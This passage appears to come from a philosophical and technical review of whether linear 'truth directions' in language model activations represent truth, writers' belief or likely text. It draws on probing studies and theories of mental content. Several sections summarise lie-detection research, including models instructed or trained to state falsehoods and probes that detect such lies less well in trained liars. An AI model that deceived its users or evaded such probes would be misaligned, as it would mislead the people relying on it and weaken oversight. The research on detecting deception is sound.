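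Ravfogel and colleagues looked for this pattern in an existing dataset, *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which labels 112,276 events mentioned in a collection of articles by whether they happened. They used 71,274 events with a definite label, of which about 2.1% were false. If the false events were spread at random, both events would be false in 0.044% of pairs from the same article. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high.

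This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Li and colleagues told their annotators to judge each event solely from the text. An event therefore counts as false when the article reports that it didn't happen. For example, the sentence "The army did not attack" may be true, but the attack it mentions would count as false. So the measurement shows that articles that deny one event tend to deny others, but it is little evidence about whether false statements cluster. The hypothesis is still plausible, since conspiracy websites and fairy tales contain far more falsehoods than encyclopedias do.

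To see what such clustering would do to a model, Ravfogel and colleagues built a small artificial dataset. Every training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "France's capital", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise the program picks both at random. A hidden variable, T, represents which of the two happened. The data doesn't include T, but the first pair almost always reveals it, because a random attribute is rarely correct.

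We can calculate the exact value of knowing T. Suppose there are a very large number N of possible attributes, and the model has memorised the correct one for every subject.

- If the model knows T, it predicts the last attribute with certainty in the true examples, at no loss. In the false ones it can only guess, at a loss of log N. Its average loss is (1 − ρ) log N.
- If the model ignores T, it does best by giving the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and each of the others about (1 − ρ)/N. Its average loss is −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/N), which equals −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ) log N.

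Subtracting one from the other leaves the saving:

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

This is the binary entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question when "yes" has probability ρ. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Knowing T saves 1 bit when half the examples are true, 0.72 bits when 80% are, and 0.08 bits when 99% are.

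### How a small model computes it

A single-layer transformer can learn to use this. When it processes the second subject, self-attention adds information from the first pair to the vector at that position. In the simplest version of the model, each subject adds its stored attribute to this vector and subtracts itself, while each attribute adds the subject it belongs to and subtracts itself. After "France's capital, Paris", these four contributions cancel. After "France's capital, Rome", the model adds Paris and Italy's capital and subtracts France's capital and Rome, which don't cancel, so the vector is longer.

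The next step, layer normalisation, rescales every vector to the same length. Suppose the vector has a part favouring "British", a part unrelated to the answer and, after the false pair, the four leftovers, all of size 1 and at right angles to each other. After the true pair, without the leftovers, the vector's length is √2, so rescaling it to length 1 reduces the part favouring "British" to about 0.71. After the false pair, the length is √6, and the same part shrinks to about 0.41. The leftover for "Paris" is just as large, so the model no longer ranks "British" above every alternative. Ravfogel and colleagues call the gain in confidence after a true pair sharpening, and it is one candidate for the computation that uses the truth direction.

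Normalisation also creates the truth direction in this model. Every vector contains a component that marks its position in the sequence. This component starts out the same size in every vector, but normalisation shrinks it more in longer vectors, and its size then indicates whether the first pair was true. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that no linear probe could separate true from false pairs before normalisation, but that one could afterwards.

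They then trained a less restricted version with 512 subjects, in which 99% of the examples were true. Within 1,000 batches, the model had memorised the facts and confidently predicted the correct attribute even when the first pair was false. The truth direction appeared quite suddenly after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident after false pairs. This is expected if training kept the direction because it reduced the loss on examples with a false first pair.

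Results from training only on true examples support the same reading. Knowing T doesn't improve prediction in this case, and the less restricted model formed no truth direction. The simplest version formed one anyway. That direction would separate true from false pairs if tested on both, but that can't be its function, because training included no false pairs. It is a by-product, like the sound of a heartbeat. A successful probe alone couldn't show whether a direction has that function or is a by-product.

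### The same pattern in larger models

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained small transformers on English sentences, pairing simple factual statements so that both were true or both were false. Again the models memorised the facts first, then developed a linear separation between true and false statements and became less confident in their predictions after a false one.

They also tested Llama-3-8B, which was trained on ordinary text. After two false sentences about which languages people speak, the model gave the correct completion of the next sentence a probability 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. Adding the truth direction to its activations raised this probability, even after false sentences. The hypothesis predicts both effects. But the drop would also occur if the model became less certain after any surprising text, since false sentences are usually surprising.

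Ravfogel and colleagues followed the process over a full training run using saved versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B. They gave each version a factual statement to complete after other statements that were either all true or all false, and measured how much more uncertain its prediction was after the false ones. They also fitted a probe to tell the two contexts apart. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

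| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe's score | Extra uncertainty after false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The two phases overlap here, probably because new facts keep appearing throughout a large model's training. The separation in Pythia also built up gradually over many layers, and layer normalisation didn't seem to create it. The toy model's mechanism is therefore only one possibility, and Ravfogel and colleagues present it that way. The incentive is more likely to carry over, because it requires only that falsehoods in a text predict further falsehoods.

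### Truth, frequency and groups of writers

In the artificial world, the "correct" attribute is the one that occurs most often with its subject. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this, and it severely limits how much their results can show about what a truth direction represents. Suppose that 99 of every 100 sentences on the cause of ulcers named stress and the rest named other causes at random. Stress would then be the "correct" attribute, and a sentence that named a bacterium would fall on the false side. The theory explains why a model would develop a direction for agreement with most of its training text, but not why that direction would follow the truth when most of the text is wrong.

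In an earlier theory, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023, *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*) suggested that accurate sources, such as the BBC and the *New York Times*, resemble one another in style and in the facts they accept. A model could learn to recognise this group, which they call a truthful persona, and then expect any member of it to be right about other subjects too. As evidence, they reported that finetuning Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, on true answers to questions that people often get wrong raised its share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74%. Finetuning on false answers reduced it to 10%.

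To test whether the grouping mattered, they trained small models on arithmetic by imaginary writers. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, so some writers might use an operator for subtraction when it properly meant addition. When some writers were reliable about every operator, the model predicted that a new writer who had used three operators properly would use a fourth properly too. When each writer was reliable about a different set of operators, the model no longer did this. It even predicted that the most truthful new writer would get the fourth operator wrong, because the writer in the training data with the most similar habits did.

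The experiment shows that a model can learn which writers think alike, but this result doesn't depend on which answers are labelled "true". Joshi and colleagues chose at random which meaning of each operator to call true, and the unreliable writers were about as consistent as the reliable ones, so swapping the labels would leave the training data essentially unchanged. Probes could also read both the "true" and the "false" answer from the model's activations, whichever kind of writer was speaking. The model seems to have computed what each group would say and then selected the answer that fit the writer, which looks more like a record of beliefs than of facts. Joshi and colleagues caution that the features that identify a truthful persona might have little to do with truth.

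Style may also matter less than their theory suggests. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that pretraining documents come without source labels, so models have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. But *Believe It or Not* (2025) finetuned models on documents asserting invented facts and found that changing the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in them had no strong effect on what the models came to accept, though replacing technical language with everyday language weakened acceptance somewhat. Ravfogel and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their model judges a passage by its first statement, without clues from style.

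### When error is as common as truth

Separating truth from frequency requires training data in which correct and incorrect answers are equally common. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, created such data from 5,000 mathematical problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The paper added up the probabilities a model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong one that the program generating the solutions could have produced, then measured the correct solution's share of that total. A model that only matched the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

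The score depended on the kind of error. If training favours truth in its own right, the score should be above 50% for every kind. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights scored 59.0%. When a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem, the same model scored 48.8%, or 49.3% when the solutions were equally long. Larger models, with up to about three billion weights, scored around 55% against random errors and 50% against a consistent false rule. Similarly, models trained on Wikipedia paragraphs alongside copies in which every "France" had become "Japan" didn't favour the originals.

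The exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution. Correct solutions received 55.6% against this rule, and Krestnikov has no explanation for the difference.

The best argument that next-token training favours truth was that storing the facts saves capacity. If that were the reason, models should score higher for correct solutions when the false rule takes more capacity to store. Krestnikov raised the number of constants that a model had to memorise to apply a false rule, from one to 64, and the score for correct solutions fell slightly, from 55.6% to 51.3%. Whether the model could predict the error mattered more than how much it had to store.

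A random mistake is like one writer's slip, and a consistent false rule is like a shared error, such as the medical opinion that stress causes ulcers. Training gave true solutions a modest advantage over random mistakes and usually none over solutions that followed a consistent false rule. But Krestnikov measured only the models' predictions. A model that gives a true and a false solution the same probability could still represent them differently in its activations, as Joshi's models did with their two answers.

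### What truth adds once belief is known

An error that many writers share can be very useful for predicting text because, in ordinary factual prose, a fact affects the text only through the writer's belief. Once that belief is known, the fact gives no further help in predicting what comes next.

To see how much this matters, suppose that half of all statements are true and that writers' beliefs match the truth 95% of the time, for true and false statements alike. Suppose also that the text after a statement agrees with it with probability 0.9 if the writer believes it and 0.1 if not. We can then calculate how uncertain a model is about whether the text that follows will agree.

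- **Tracking nothing.** Agreement has probability 0.5, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty.
- **Tracking truth.** After a true statement, the probability of agreement is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. After a false one it is 0.14. Either way, H₂(0.86) ≈ 0.58 bits remain.
- **Tracking belief.** The probability is 0.9 or 0.1, which leaves H₂(0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits.
- **Tracking both.** The uncertainty is still 0.47 bits, because truth adds nothing.

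Tracking truth alone lowers the loss almost four-fifths as much as tracking writers' beliefs. A direction that tracked truth would therefore be useful for prediction, and training could easily strengthen one. But wherever writers' beliefs differed from the truth, shifting the direction towards belief would lower the loss further.

However, some text doesn't depend on belief, such as automatic temperature logs and tables of results, which give the winner of a match even if everyone expected the other team to win. Suppose 20% of texts are like this, and that in these texts agreement has probability 0.9 if the statement is true and 0.1 if it is false. Suppose also that the model can't tell which kind of text it is reading.

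| What the model tracks | Probability of agreeing text | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.868 after a true statement | 0.563 bits |
| Belief | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.86 = 0.892 after a believed statement | 0.494 bits |
| Both | 0.9 if the statement is true and believed; 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 if it is believed but false | 0.487 bits |

The last figure is an average over all statements. Truth and belief agree for 95% of them, which leaves H₂(0.9) ≈ 0.469 bits of uncertainty per statement, and disagree for the other 5%, which leaves H₂(0.74) ≈ 0.827 bits. The average is 0.95 × 0.469 + 0.05 × 0.827 ≈ 0.487 bits. Learning the truth when the belief is already known now removes about 0.007 bits, while learning the belief when the truth is already known removes 0.076 bits, about eleven times as much.

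The assumption that the model can't tell the texts apart probably understates the benefit of using truth, since a temperature log looks nothing like a newspaper column. If the model can always distinguish them, it can use truth for the logs and belief for the columns. Truth then saves 0.2 × (0.584 − 0.469) ≈ 0.023 bits, about three times as much as before. This is still small, but training on trillions of tokens can select for small advantages, so the example doesn't rule out selection for truth. It does suggest that next-token training, with no other reward, favors belief more strongly than truth whenever the two conflict.

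The 20% is an illustration, and nobody knows the real proportion. In these examples, truth becomes the better single thing to track once more than half the text depends directly on the facts. Game records may meet that condition, which fits Coelho Mollo and Millière's view that next-token training selects for content about the world only in limited domains.

"Belief" can also mean either the writer's own belief or the prevailing opinion. Once the writer's own belief is known, the truth adds nothing to a prediction of the text, but it can still improve a prediction based on prevailing opinion. When Robin Warren wrote about bacteria in the stomach in the early 1980s, most doctors still blamed stress for ulcers. Someone who knew only what most doctors believed would have predicted Warren's text badly, and someone who also knew the truth would have had a better chance. If dissenters are right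 more often than chance, a model predicts text somewhat better by tracking truth alongside general opinion, even if every text expresses somebody's belief. Under the belief account, a truth direction represents what people who write on the matter hold true, which is closer to general opinion than to one writer's belief.

The screening-off argument for the belief account can also be used against it. A writer's belief affects the loss only through what the writer writes next. Once a model has the right probability for text that agrees with a statement, information about the writer's belief cannot improve its prediction of agreement. When sellers praise a tonic they know is useless, tracking their beliefs would make the prediction worse unless the model also tracked their dishonesty. A defender of the belief account can reply that a belief helps to predict much besides agreement. A doctor who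 thinks that stress causes ulcers will recommend rest, ask about the patient's job and ignore antibiotics. A single representation of the belief could help predict all of this, whereas the probability of agreeing text would help predict only part of it.

### Neander's and Fodor's verdicts

The loss shows which information was useful, but not every theory of content equates content with useful information. On Neander's theory, a state can represent only its causes, so it cannot represent that agreeing text is likely to follow, since that text comes later. The remaining candidates are the words in the context window, the writer's belief and the fact.

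Neander's clause about means rules out the words as the content. Responding to them was useful because they revealed what the writer believed, which also shaped the next token, so the model responded to the words as a means of responding to the belief. It is harder to argue that the model responded to the belief as a means of responding to the fact. In Schulte's example, the toad responded to redness as a means of responding to potassium because it needed potassium. But the fact helps a model predict ordinary prose only so far as the writer believes it. Neander's theory therefore seems to support writers' belief as the content for most text, and truth for logs and records, where no belief comes between the fact and the words.

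It is doubtful that her theory applies here. She meant it for perception, and extending such a theory to other kinds of content remains a challenge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A truth direction depends on comparing a sentence with stored knowledge, which goes beyond perceiving the sentence. The causal chain is also less direct than it seems. A researcher who types "Paris is in Australia" doesn't believe it, and the beliefs of earlier writers affect the activation only through the weights, which training had already fixed. One could count those beliefs as causes, but they are much less direct than a fly in front of a frog.

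Even the exclusion of later text can be challenged. In an objection reported in the encyclopedia, Todd Ganson argues that vision uses cues that correlate with an object's distance but aren't causally related to it. If a visual state can represent distance on that basis, a truth direction could represent later text without being caused by it.

Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence also favours belief over truth. If writers formed their beliefs without regard to the facts, those beliefs would still affect what they wrote, and therefore the activation, but the facts would have almost no influence on it. If writers' beliefs had no effect on what they wrote, the facts would lose their influence too, except through the logs and records. The facts' influence on the activation therefore depends on the beliefs' influence, and not the other way round.

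By the same test, however, the direction represents wording rather than belief, because the same sentences would still produce the same activations if every writer became a liar. As with the images on the frog's retina, the argument keeps moving the content closer to the system. The same difficulty also arises, because "Paris is in France" and "sixty-one is larger than fifty" have no wording in common that a single law could cover. Fodor's theory might then assign the direction no content.

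One could reply that such sentences do share a property, because they all match what the training text says. This would favour something close to likely text, and it fits the toy model, which compares each attribute with the one it has stored. But Fodor requires the dependence to hold now, and the training text no longer affects a finished model. If someone rewrote every medical book from the 1970s tomorrow, the model's weights would not change. The same condition is also a problem for belief and truth, because most of a finished model's connections to writers and facts were formed in the past.

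## Experiments in which truth, belief and likely text differ

Arguments about training can show which content would have been useful to a model, and experiments on the trained model can test how a truth direction behaves when truth, writers' belief and likely text differ. For four kinds of statement, the table shows which side of the direction each would fall on if the direction represented each of these three candidates. "Writers' belief" here means prevailing opinion.

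| Statement | Truth | Writers' belief | "This is probable text" | "Agreeing text is likely to follow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated statement: "The city of Paris is not in France" | False side | False side | True side | False side |
| Common misconception: "Stress causes ulcers" (text from before 1980) | False side | True side | True side | True side |
| Improbable truth: "A canoe is longer than a spoon" | True side | True side | False side | True side |
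| Character's claim: "The earth is flat", said by a flat-earther | False side | False side | True side | True side |

The negated statement counts as probable text because, after "The city of Paris is not in", a model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country. The last entry for the flat-earther assumes that the character keeps talking.

Only the misconception separates truth from writers' beliefs. Nearly all the experiments so far concern the other three kinds, which are much easier to study because researchers can label them without finding errors that most writers share.

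### Negated statements and improbable answers

Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability in LLaMA-2-70B. It was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for statements about Spanish words, so a probe fitted to these statements could have been tracking probability instead of truth. Adding "not" to the statements changed the correlations to −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for Spanish words. To look for a probability direction unrelated to truth, they also assembled 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text, each ending in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely.

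A direction for probable text should therefore rank false negated statements above true ones. The probes that Poulis and colleagues fitted to the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct do this. Between layers 4 and 10, they score close to 0 on negated statements, where 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a complete reversal of the correct ranking. The direction in these layers could represent either probable text or the association between a city and its country. The reversal disappears in the middle layers, so the direction found there represents neither.

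The change is gradual. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained the failures under negation by distinguishing a direction that reverses when a statement contains "not" from one that stays the same. Poulis and colleagues measured both directions across the layers. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the steady one for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about a third, and in later layers the steady one accounted for more.

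This helps with an older dispute about why some probes fail on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann found such failures in probes that read the activations of LLaMA 30B, and attributed them to the probing methods. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute them to the models. They fitted simple probes to affirmative statements on six topics and tested them on the negations, counting any score above 0.5 as a success. The probes succeeded on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and five in Llama-3.1-70B. They succeeded on all six only in the version of Llama-3.1-70B trained to follow instructions.

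A score just above 0.5 is a low standard, but the trend is clear. Some of the failures may still come from the choice of layer. Bao and colleagues applied their probes to a single layer of each model. For Llama-3.1-8B it was the 12th or 13th, about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched. The same probes might have succeeded on more topics a few layers later.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, made true answers improbable in a different way. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a long quiz that awarded a point for each wrong answer. After 16 rounds, the mean log probability was −0.001 for wrong answers and −4.383 for right ones, or probabilities of about 99.9% and 1.2%. A probe fitted to Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities and Spanish words still ranked the right answers above the wrong ones, with a score of 0.98.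 The same kind of probe scored 0.96 in Gemma 3 27B but only 0.59 in Gemma 4 31B.

For most of these models, then, the direction in the middle layers does not represent whether a statement is probable text. It could still represent whether the text that follows will agree with the statement. In the quiz, the message after each wrong answer called it factually incorrect, so a direction that represented later agreement would also have ranked wrong answers lower. Similarly, ordinary text that says Paris is not in Australia will go on to agree with that statement. The direction could also represent what writers believe, because, as Levinstein and Herrmann had pointed out, a probe can pass tests of consistency by finding what most people accept.

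### What a character believes

The method of Collin Burns and colleagues, which uses no labels, takes each statement x⁺ with its negation x⁻ and looks for a direction along which the two receive probabilities that add up to 1 and are not both close to a half. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, give the loss for each pair as

L = [1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]².

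A text might describe a hostile film review that a character called Alice has misread as favourable. A probe that tracked the truth might give "the review is favourable" a probability of 0.1 and its negation 0.9, while one that tracked Alice's opinion might give them 0.9 and 0.1. The first term of the loss is zero for both probes and the second is 0.01 for both, so the method does not favour the probe that tracks the truth.

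According to Schouten and colleagues, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that for any probe of this kind, another probe can track an arbitrary feature with the same loss. In the experiments by Farquhar's group, unsupervised probes failed to track truth whenever another feature, such as the opinion of a person mentioned in the text, was more prominent. This is a serious objection to the method, but it doesn't show that the model has no direction for truth. Researchers can use labels to look for the truth and a person's opinion separately.

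Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used short stories to separate what is true from what a character believes. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers followed each version with a statement that the pitcher contained either almond milk or oat milk. They gave each statement two labels, one based on what was in the pitcher and the other on what Noor believed. The two labels were opposites when Noor missed the swap.

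They then fitted probes to the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the units that carry information from one position in the text to another. Probes on many heads could identify what was in the pitcher. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at identifying what Noor believed, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time. Some heads carried both kinds of information.

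So a model can represent what a character believes separately from what happened in the story. A direction that tracks what happened doesn't represent whatever belief the text last mentioned. However, the narrator also says what happened, and the narrator's later sentences will agree. Zhu and colleagues' result is therefore what we would expect whether the direction represents truth within the story, the narrator's view or agreement with the text that follows.

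### What the surrounding text asserts

The text before a statement makes a large difference to the statement's position along a truth direction, which it would not if the direction stored only settled facts. Schouten and colleagues gave models school science questions, such as whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June, followed by a proposed answer. In some prompts they first stated relevant premises, for example that New York is in the northern hemisphere. They fitted the probes to prompts without premises.

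In Llama-2-7B, adding the premises raised the average probability of answers they supported from 0.50 to 0.78 and lowered the average for answers they contradicted to 0.24. When the prompt called the same premises incorrect, the averages were 0.59 and 0.41, so the denial removed about two-thirds of the premises' effect. The premises are general facts about the world, which remain true even when a prompt denies them.

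This means that the direction partly follows what the writer of the prompt accepts, but it could still represent truth. A reader who believes most of what she reads will change her mind about an answer when a text denies the premises behind it, and her opinion is still about whether the answer is true.

Another of their results is hard to explain whether the probe tracks truth, writers' beliefs or likely text. Premises on unrelated subjects typically shifted the probe's output 0.90 times as much as relevant premises did, and strings of random characters shifted it 1.04 times as much, though random characters change neither the facts nor anybody's beliefs. Fitting the probes to prompts that contained premises roughly halved the effect, to 0.52 for random characters, so the original probes were partly responsible. The remaining effect seems to come from error, or from a direction that mixes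 truth with something about the form of the prompt.

Models don't simply accept what a prompt asserts, either. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false claims (for example, that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995) under a "facts" label in the instructions to Qwen3-8B. They read the activations with a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation in a middle layer makes the model more likely to produce. At each layer, they counted how many of the top ten words were ones such as "false" or "mistaken". The average count over layers 16 to 28 was 0.534 just after the model read a false claim, compared with 0.007 after a true one.

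Qwen usually objected to false claims, and it maintained one through two challenges in only 0.6% of conversations, so words for falsehood might appear only because the model is about to object. But Sutradhar and Roger also had the unmodified model read long answers, written by a retrained version, that treated the claim as established. The words still appeared well above their usual rate, even though the model could reasonably have predicted more agreement by then. This is evidence against the idea that the model's representation of falsehood is a prediction that the current text will disagree with the claim. However, the lens doesn't measure position along a truth direction, so the result may not hold for truth directions.

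### Models that play a role

Chatbots can speak as a flat-earther or a medieval physician when instructed to. Von Klinski and colleagues used this to test whether probes follow the character's answers or the model's usual ones. They collected 8,916 responses from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered each question once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters who reject the right answer.

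A probe could do well on these responses just by detecting the instruction to play a conspiracy theorist. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same instruction. The model received "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist", then a question about the 1969 moon landing, then one of its own earlier answers, either that the landing was real or that the government filmed it on a secret set.

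In a second test, the instructions described a character called Nora who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and added that the reply need not share her view. A third test asked the model to put the answer to a sum in square brackets, and offered the right number in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. The table gives the scores of two probes. The researchers fitted the first to plain and negated statements about cities and Spanish words. They fitted the second to similar material in chat form, and to questions, such as whether oxygen has the symbol O, that followed an instruction always to answer "No". They labelled the replies to these questions by the facts, although the model gave more than 99% of the probability to the wrong reply.

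| Model | Probe fitted to | Both answers in character | Truth against Nora's belief | Truth against the format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Plain statements | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Statements and contrary orders | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Plain statements | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Statements and contrary orders | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Plain statements | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
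| Gemma 4 31B | Statements and contrary orders | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In Gemma 4, the direction fitted to plain statements agreed with Nora almost every time. In the other two models, it scored a wrong answer in the correct brackets higher than a correct answer in the wrong brackets. None of the four candidates predicts this second result. It suggests that the direction represents whether a reply is appropriate, which would match truth in a list of statements about cities but differ from it in conversation. The probe may also have worked less well in the new setting because the researchers had fitted it to bare sentences.

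The other probe shows that each model also contains a direction along which true answers score higher than answers that suit the character. This direction represents neither the character's beliefs nor probable text. It probably doesn't represent agreeing text either, at least if that means text that agrees with the current conversation, because a flat-earther who has just called the earth flat will probably keep saying so.

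It separated answers least well for fictional characters. In Gemma 3, its score was 0.69 for a British wizard from the world of Harry Potter, against 0.98 for a medieval physician. The researchers suggest that a model may entangle facts about a thoroughly described imaginary world with facts about the real one. An account based on agreement also predicts a somewhat lower score for the wizard, since most text about the wizard's world agrees with what the wizard would say.

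The experiment could not separate truth from what most people accept. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly in all five attempts, and informed opinion is also correct on such questions. Most modern writers also reject the historical characters' discredited theories. All three models had further training as assistants, so the results don't show what next-token training alone produces.

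Larger models may give clearer readings. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four ways of detecting lies that models were instructed to tell, using 31 openly available models with two billion to a trillion parameters. All four worked better in more capable models, but the three that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on models that had been trained, rather than instructed, to say the opposite of what they believed.

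### Statements about things that don't exist

A single truth direction scores every statement as closer to true or closer to false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested probes on statements that a model can have no information about, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", where both names are invented. In 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, probes fitted only to true and false statements often classified the invented statements as true or false with high confidence, even though the probes could abstain.

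They then fitted separate probes for true, false and neither. These worked better and carried over better to other subjects. The directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites. By one measure, the pair amounted to 1.93 independent directions, whereas two directions on a single line would amount to about 1. The truth direction described in earlier studies may therefore combine two signals, one for statements that what the model has learned supports and one for statements that conflict with it.

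The invented cities are hard to explain if a truth direction represents whether later text will agree with a statement. A text that places Staakess in Marbate will almost certainly go on treating it as being there, so the statement's activation should group with those of true statements. But a probe for "true" can separate the two. If the direction represents truth or writers' beliefs, there could be a third response besides true and false, since the model has no information about Staakess and no writer has an opinion on it. The evidence is limited because invented names are also unfamiliar, and the third signal might be a response to that.

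### Whether stability shows what the direction is about

Dretske argued that if a state keeps acquiring new signs, its lasting content is whatever the signs have in common. Truth directions partly fit this description. Poulis and colleagues fitted a probe to sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" and applied it at layer 25 to plain, negated and combined statements about cities. Its average score was 0.96, although the sums and the sentences share almost no words.

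New signs can also appear after training. Schouten and colleagues told models that a picture showed four children playing in water, then presented the statement that the children were wet. The models were not given the picture, so the description was their only evidence. In Llama-2-7B, probes fitted to prompts of this kind gave an average probability of 0.90 to statements that followed from the description and 0.10 to those that contradicted it. This partly answers Loewer's objection that learning ends and leaves a fixed list of stimuli, because there is no limit to the descriptions that can move an activation to the true side, even though the weights no longer change.

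The stability of truth directions has limits. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe fitted to similar statements about two cities scored 0.57 on them, while one fitted to the five-city statements themselves scored 0.82, so the model carried the information along a different direction. When "Is the following correct?" came before a simple factual statement, the direction that separated true from false was nearly perpendicular to the one found without the question. A model seems to have several truth directions, each of which works for only some statements and prompts.

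If a direction is stable, Dretske's argument rules out the nearest candidates for what it represents, such as particular wordings, the presence of "not" or the association between two names. It doesn't show whether the direction represents truth or writers' belief, because a belief feature could be just as stable. The doctors who blamed stress for ulcers expressed this belief in direct statements, denials of other causes and advice to rest, in both Spanish and English. A feature that represented this belief would pass the same tests of wording and negation as one that represented truth.

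On Schulte's theory, a state that stays the same across very different stimuli represents its most natural normal cause, or the nearest one if several qualify. This rules out the many wordings, because a long disjunction of wordings is not a natural cause. It also rules out agreement with later text, because later text is not a cause of the state. The writer's belief and the fact remain, and in ordinary prose the belief is the nearer cause, just as the insect's redness was nearer than its potassium in the toad example. So the more reliably a truth direction works across changes of wording and subject, the stronger the case that it represents belief. However, Schulte designed the theory for sensory perception, and someone who thinks the direction represents truth could refuse to extend the theory to a state that also draws on stored knowledge.

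Statements that nobody has ever considered would be a fairer test, since they are true or false but nobody has beliefs about them. The five-city lists are surely among them, as are most sums of about the same length as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13". The direction for simple facts fails on both tasks. When the prompt asked whether such sums were correct, even a probe fitted to them scored only 0.59. One would expect this if the direction represented writers' beliefs, but also if it represented truth and the model was too small to work out the answer. Poulis and colleagues tested no model larger than nine billion parameters, and testing one that can do the sums would be much more informative.

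### Truth with errors or belief without them

The remaining case is the misconceptions in the second row of the opening table. Suppose researchers collected 1,000 statements from before 1980, including 50 on which most writers were wrong, and found that the direction in the model trained on that period's text classified every statement as most writers did. It would then match the truth on only 950 statements, and the researchers might naturally conclude that it represents opinion.

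But a medical student in 1975 who had learned everything from the same writers could give the same 1,000 answers. Her answers would match prevailing opinion too, but nobody would say that her beliefs were about opinion. She would be wrong 50 times, for example in believing that stress causes ulcers. Someone hired to report what doctors think could give the same answers without making a mistake. We couldn't tell from the answers alone which person had given them, because the two differ in what their answers were supposed to match.

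A list of statements with their positions along a truth direction in a model's activations is consistent with the direction representing either truth or writers' beliefs, since both allow for errors. Counting the errors doesn't help, because a direction that represents truth can still misplace many statements if the model's evidence is bad. Finding the direction in more layers or larger models would add positions to the list but wouldn't distinguish the two interpretations.

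Some results would still be hard to explain on one of the readings. If the model marked 30 of the 50 misconceptions as false, the belief account would imply that it had made 30 separate mistakes about people's opinions, all of which happened to match the truth. Researchers could also add a passage stating that doctors still blame stress but that biopsies and treatment trials point to a bacterium. The student would then change her answer about ulcers, but the person reporting on doctors would not. If the activation moved to the false side, the belief account would imply that this sensible response to the evidence was a malfunction. None of the experiments described here includes such a test.

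Even that test would rest on a judgement about which responses are malfunctions, which teleosemantics makes by looking at function. The student uses her answer to treat patients, who recover or don't. The other person hands over a report, which could be checked by surveying doctors. To make the same distinction for the model, researchers have to find out how its later layers use the activation and what training rewarded them for doing.

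## Which later computations use the direction

Different computations in a model's later layers might use a truth direction to adjust confidence in the next token, choose an answer, retract an answer or decide what code to write. Each succeeds under different conditions, so what the direction represents may depend on which of them came to use it during training.

### What counts as a use

On Millikan's theory, the direction represents whatever it had to correspond to for some later mechanism to succeed in the Normal way, meaning the way that explains why training kept that mechanism. The correspondence has to follow one rule for a whole family of signals. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a beaver slaps the water with its tail and other beavers dive for cover. Each splash has to correspond to danger at the same place and time, or the dive wastes energy. For a truth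 direction, the right rule is the one that explains the mechanism's past successes. It could pair the true side with the statement being true, or with the text that follows agreeing with the statement.

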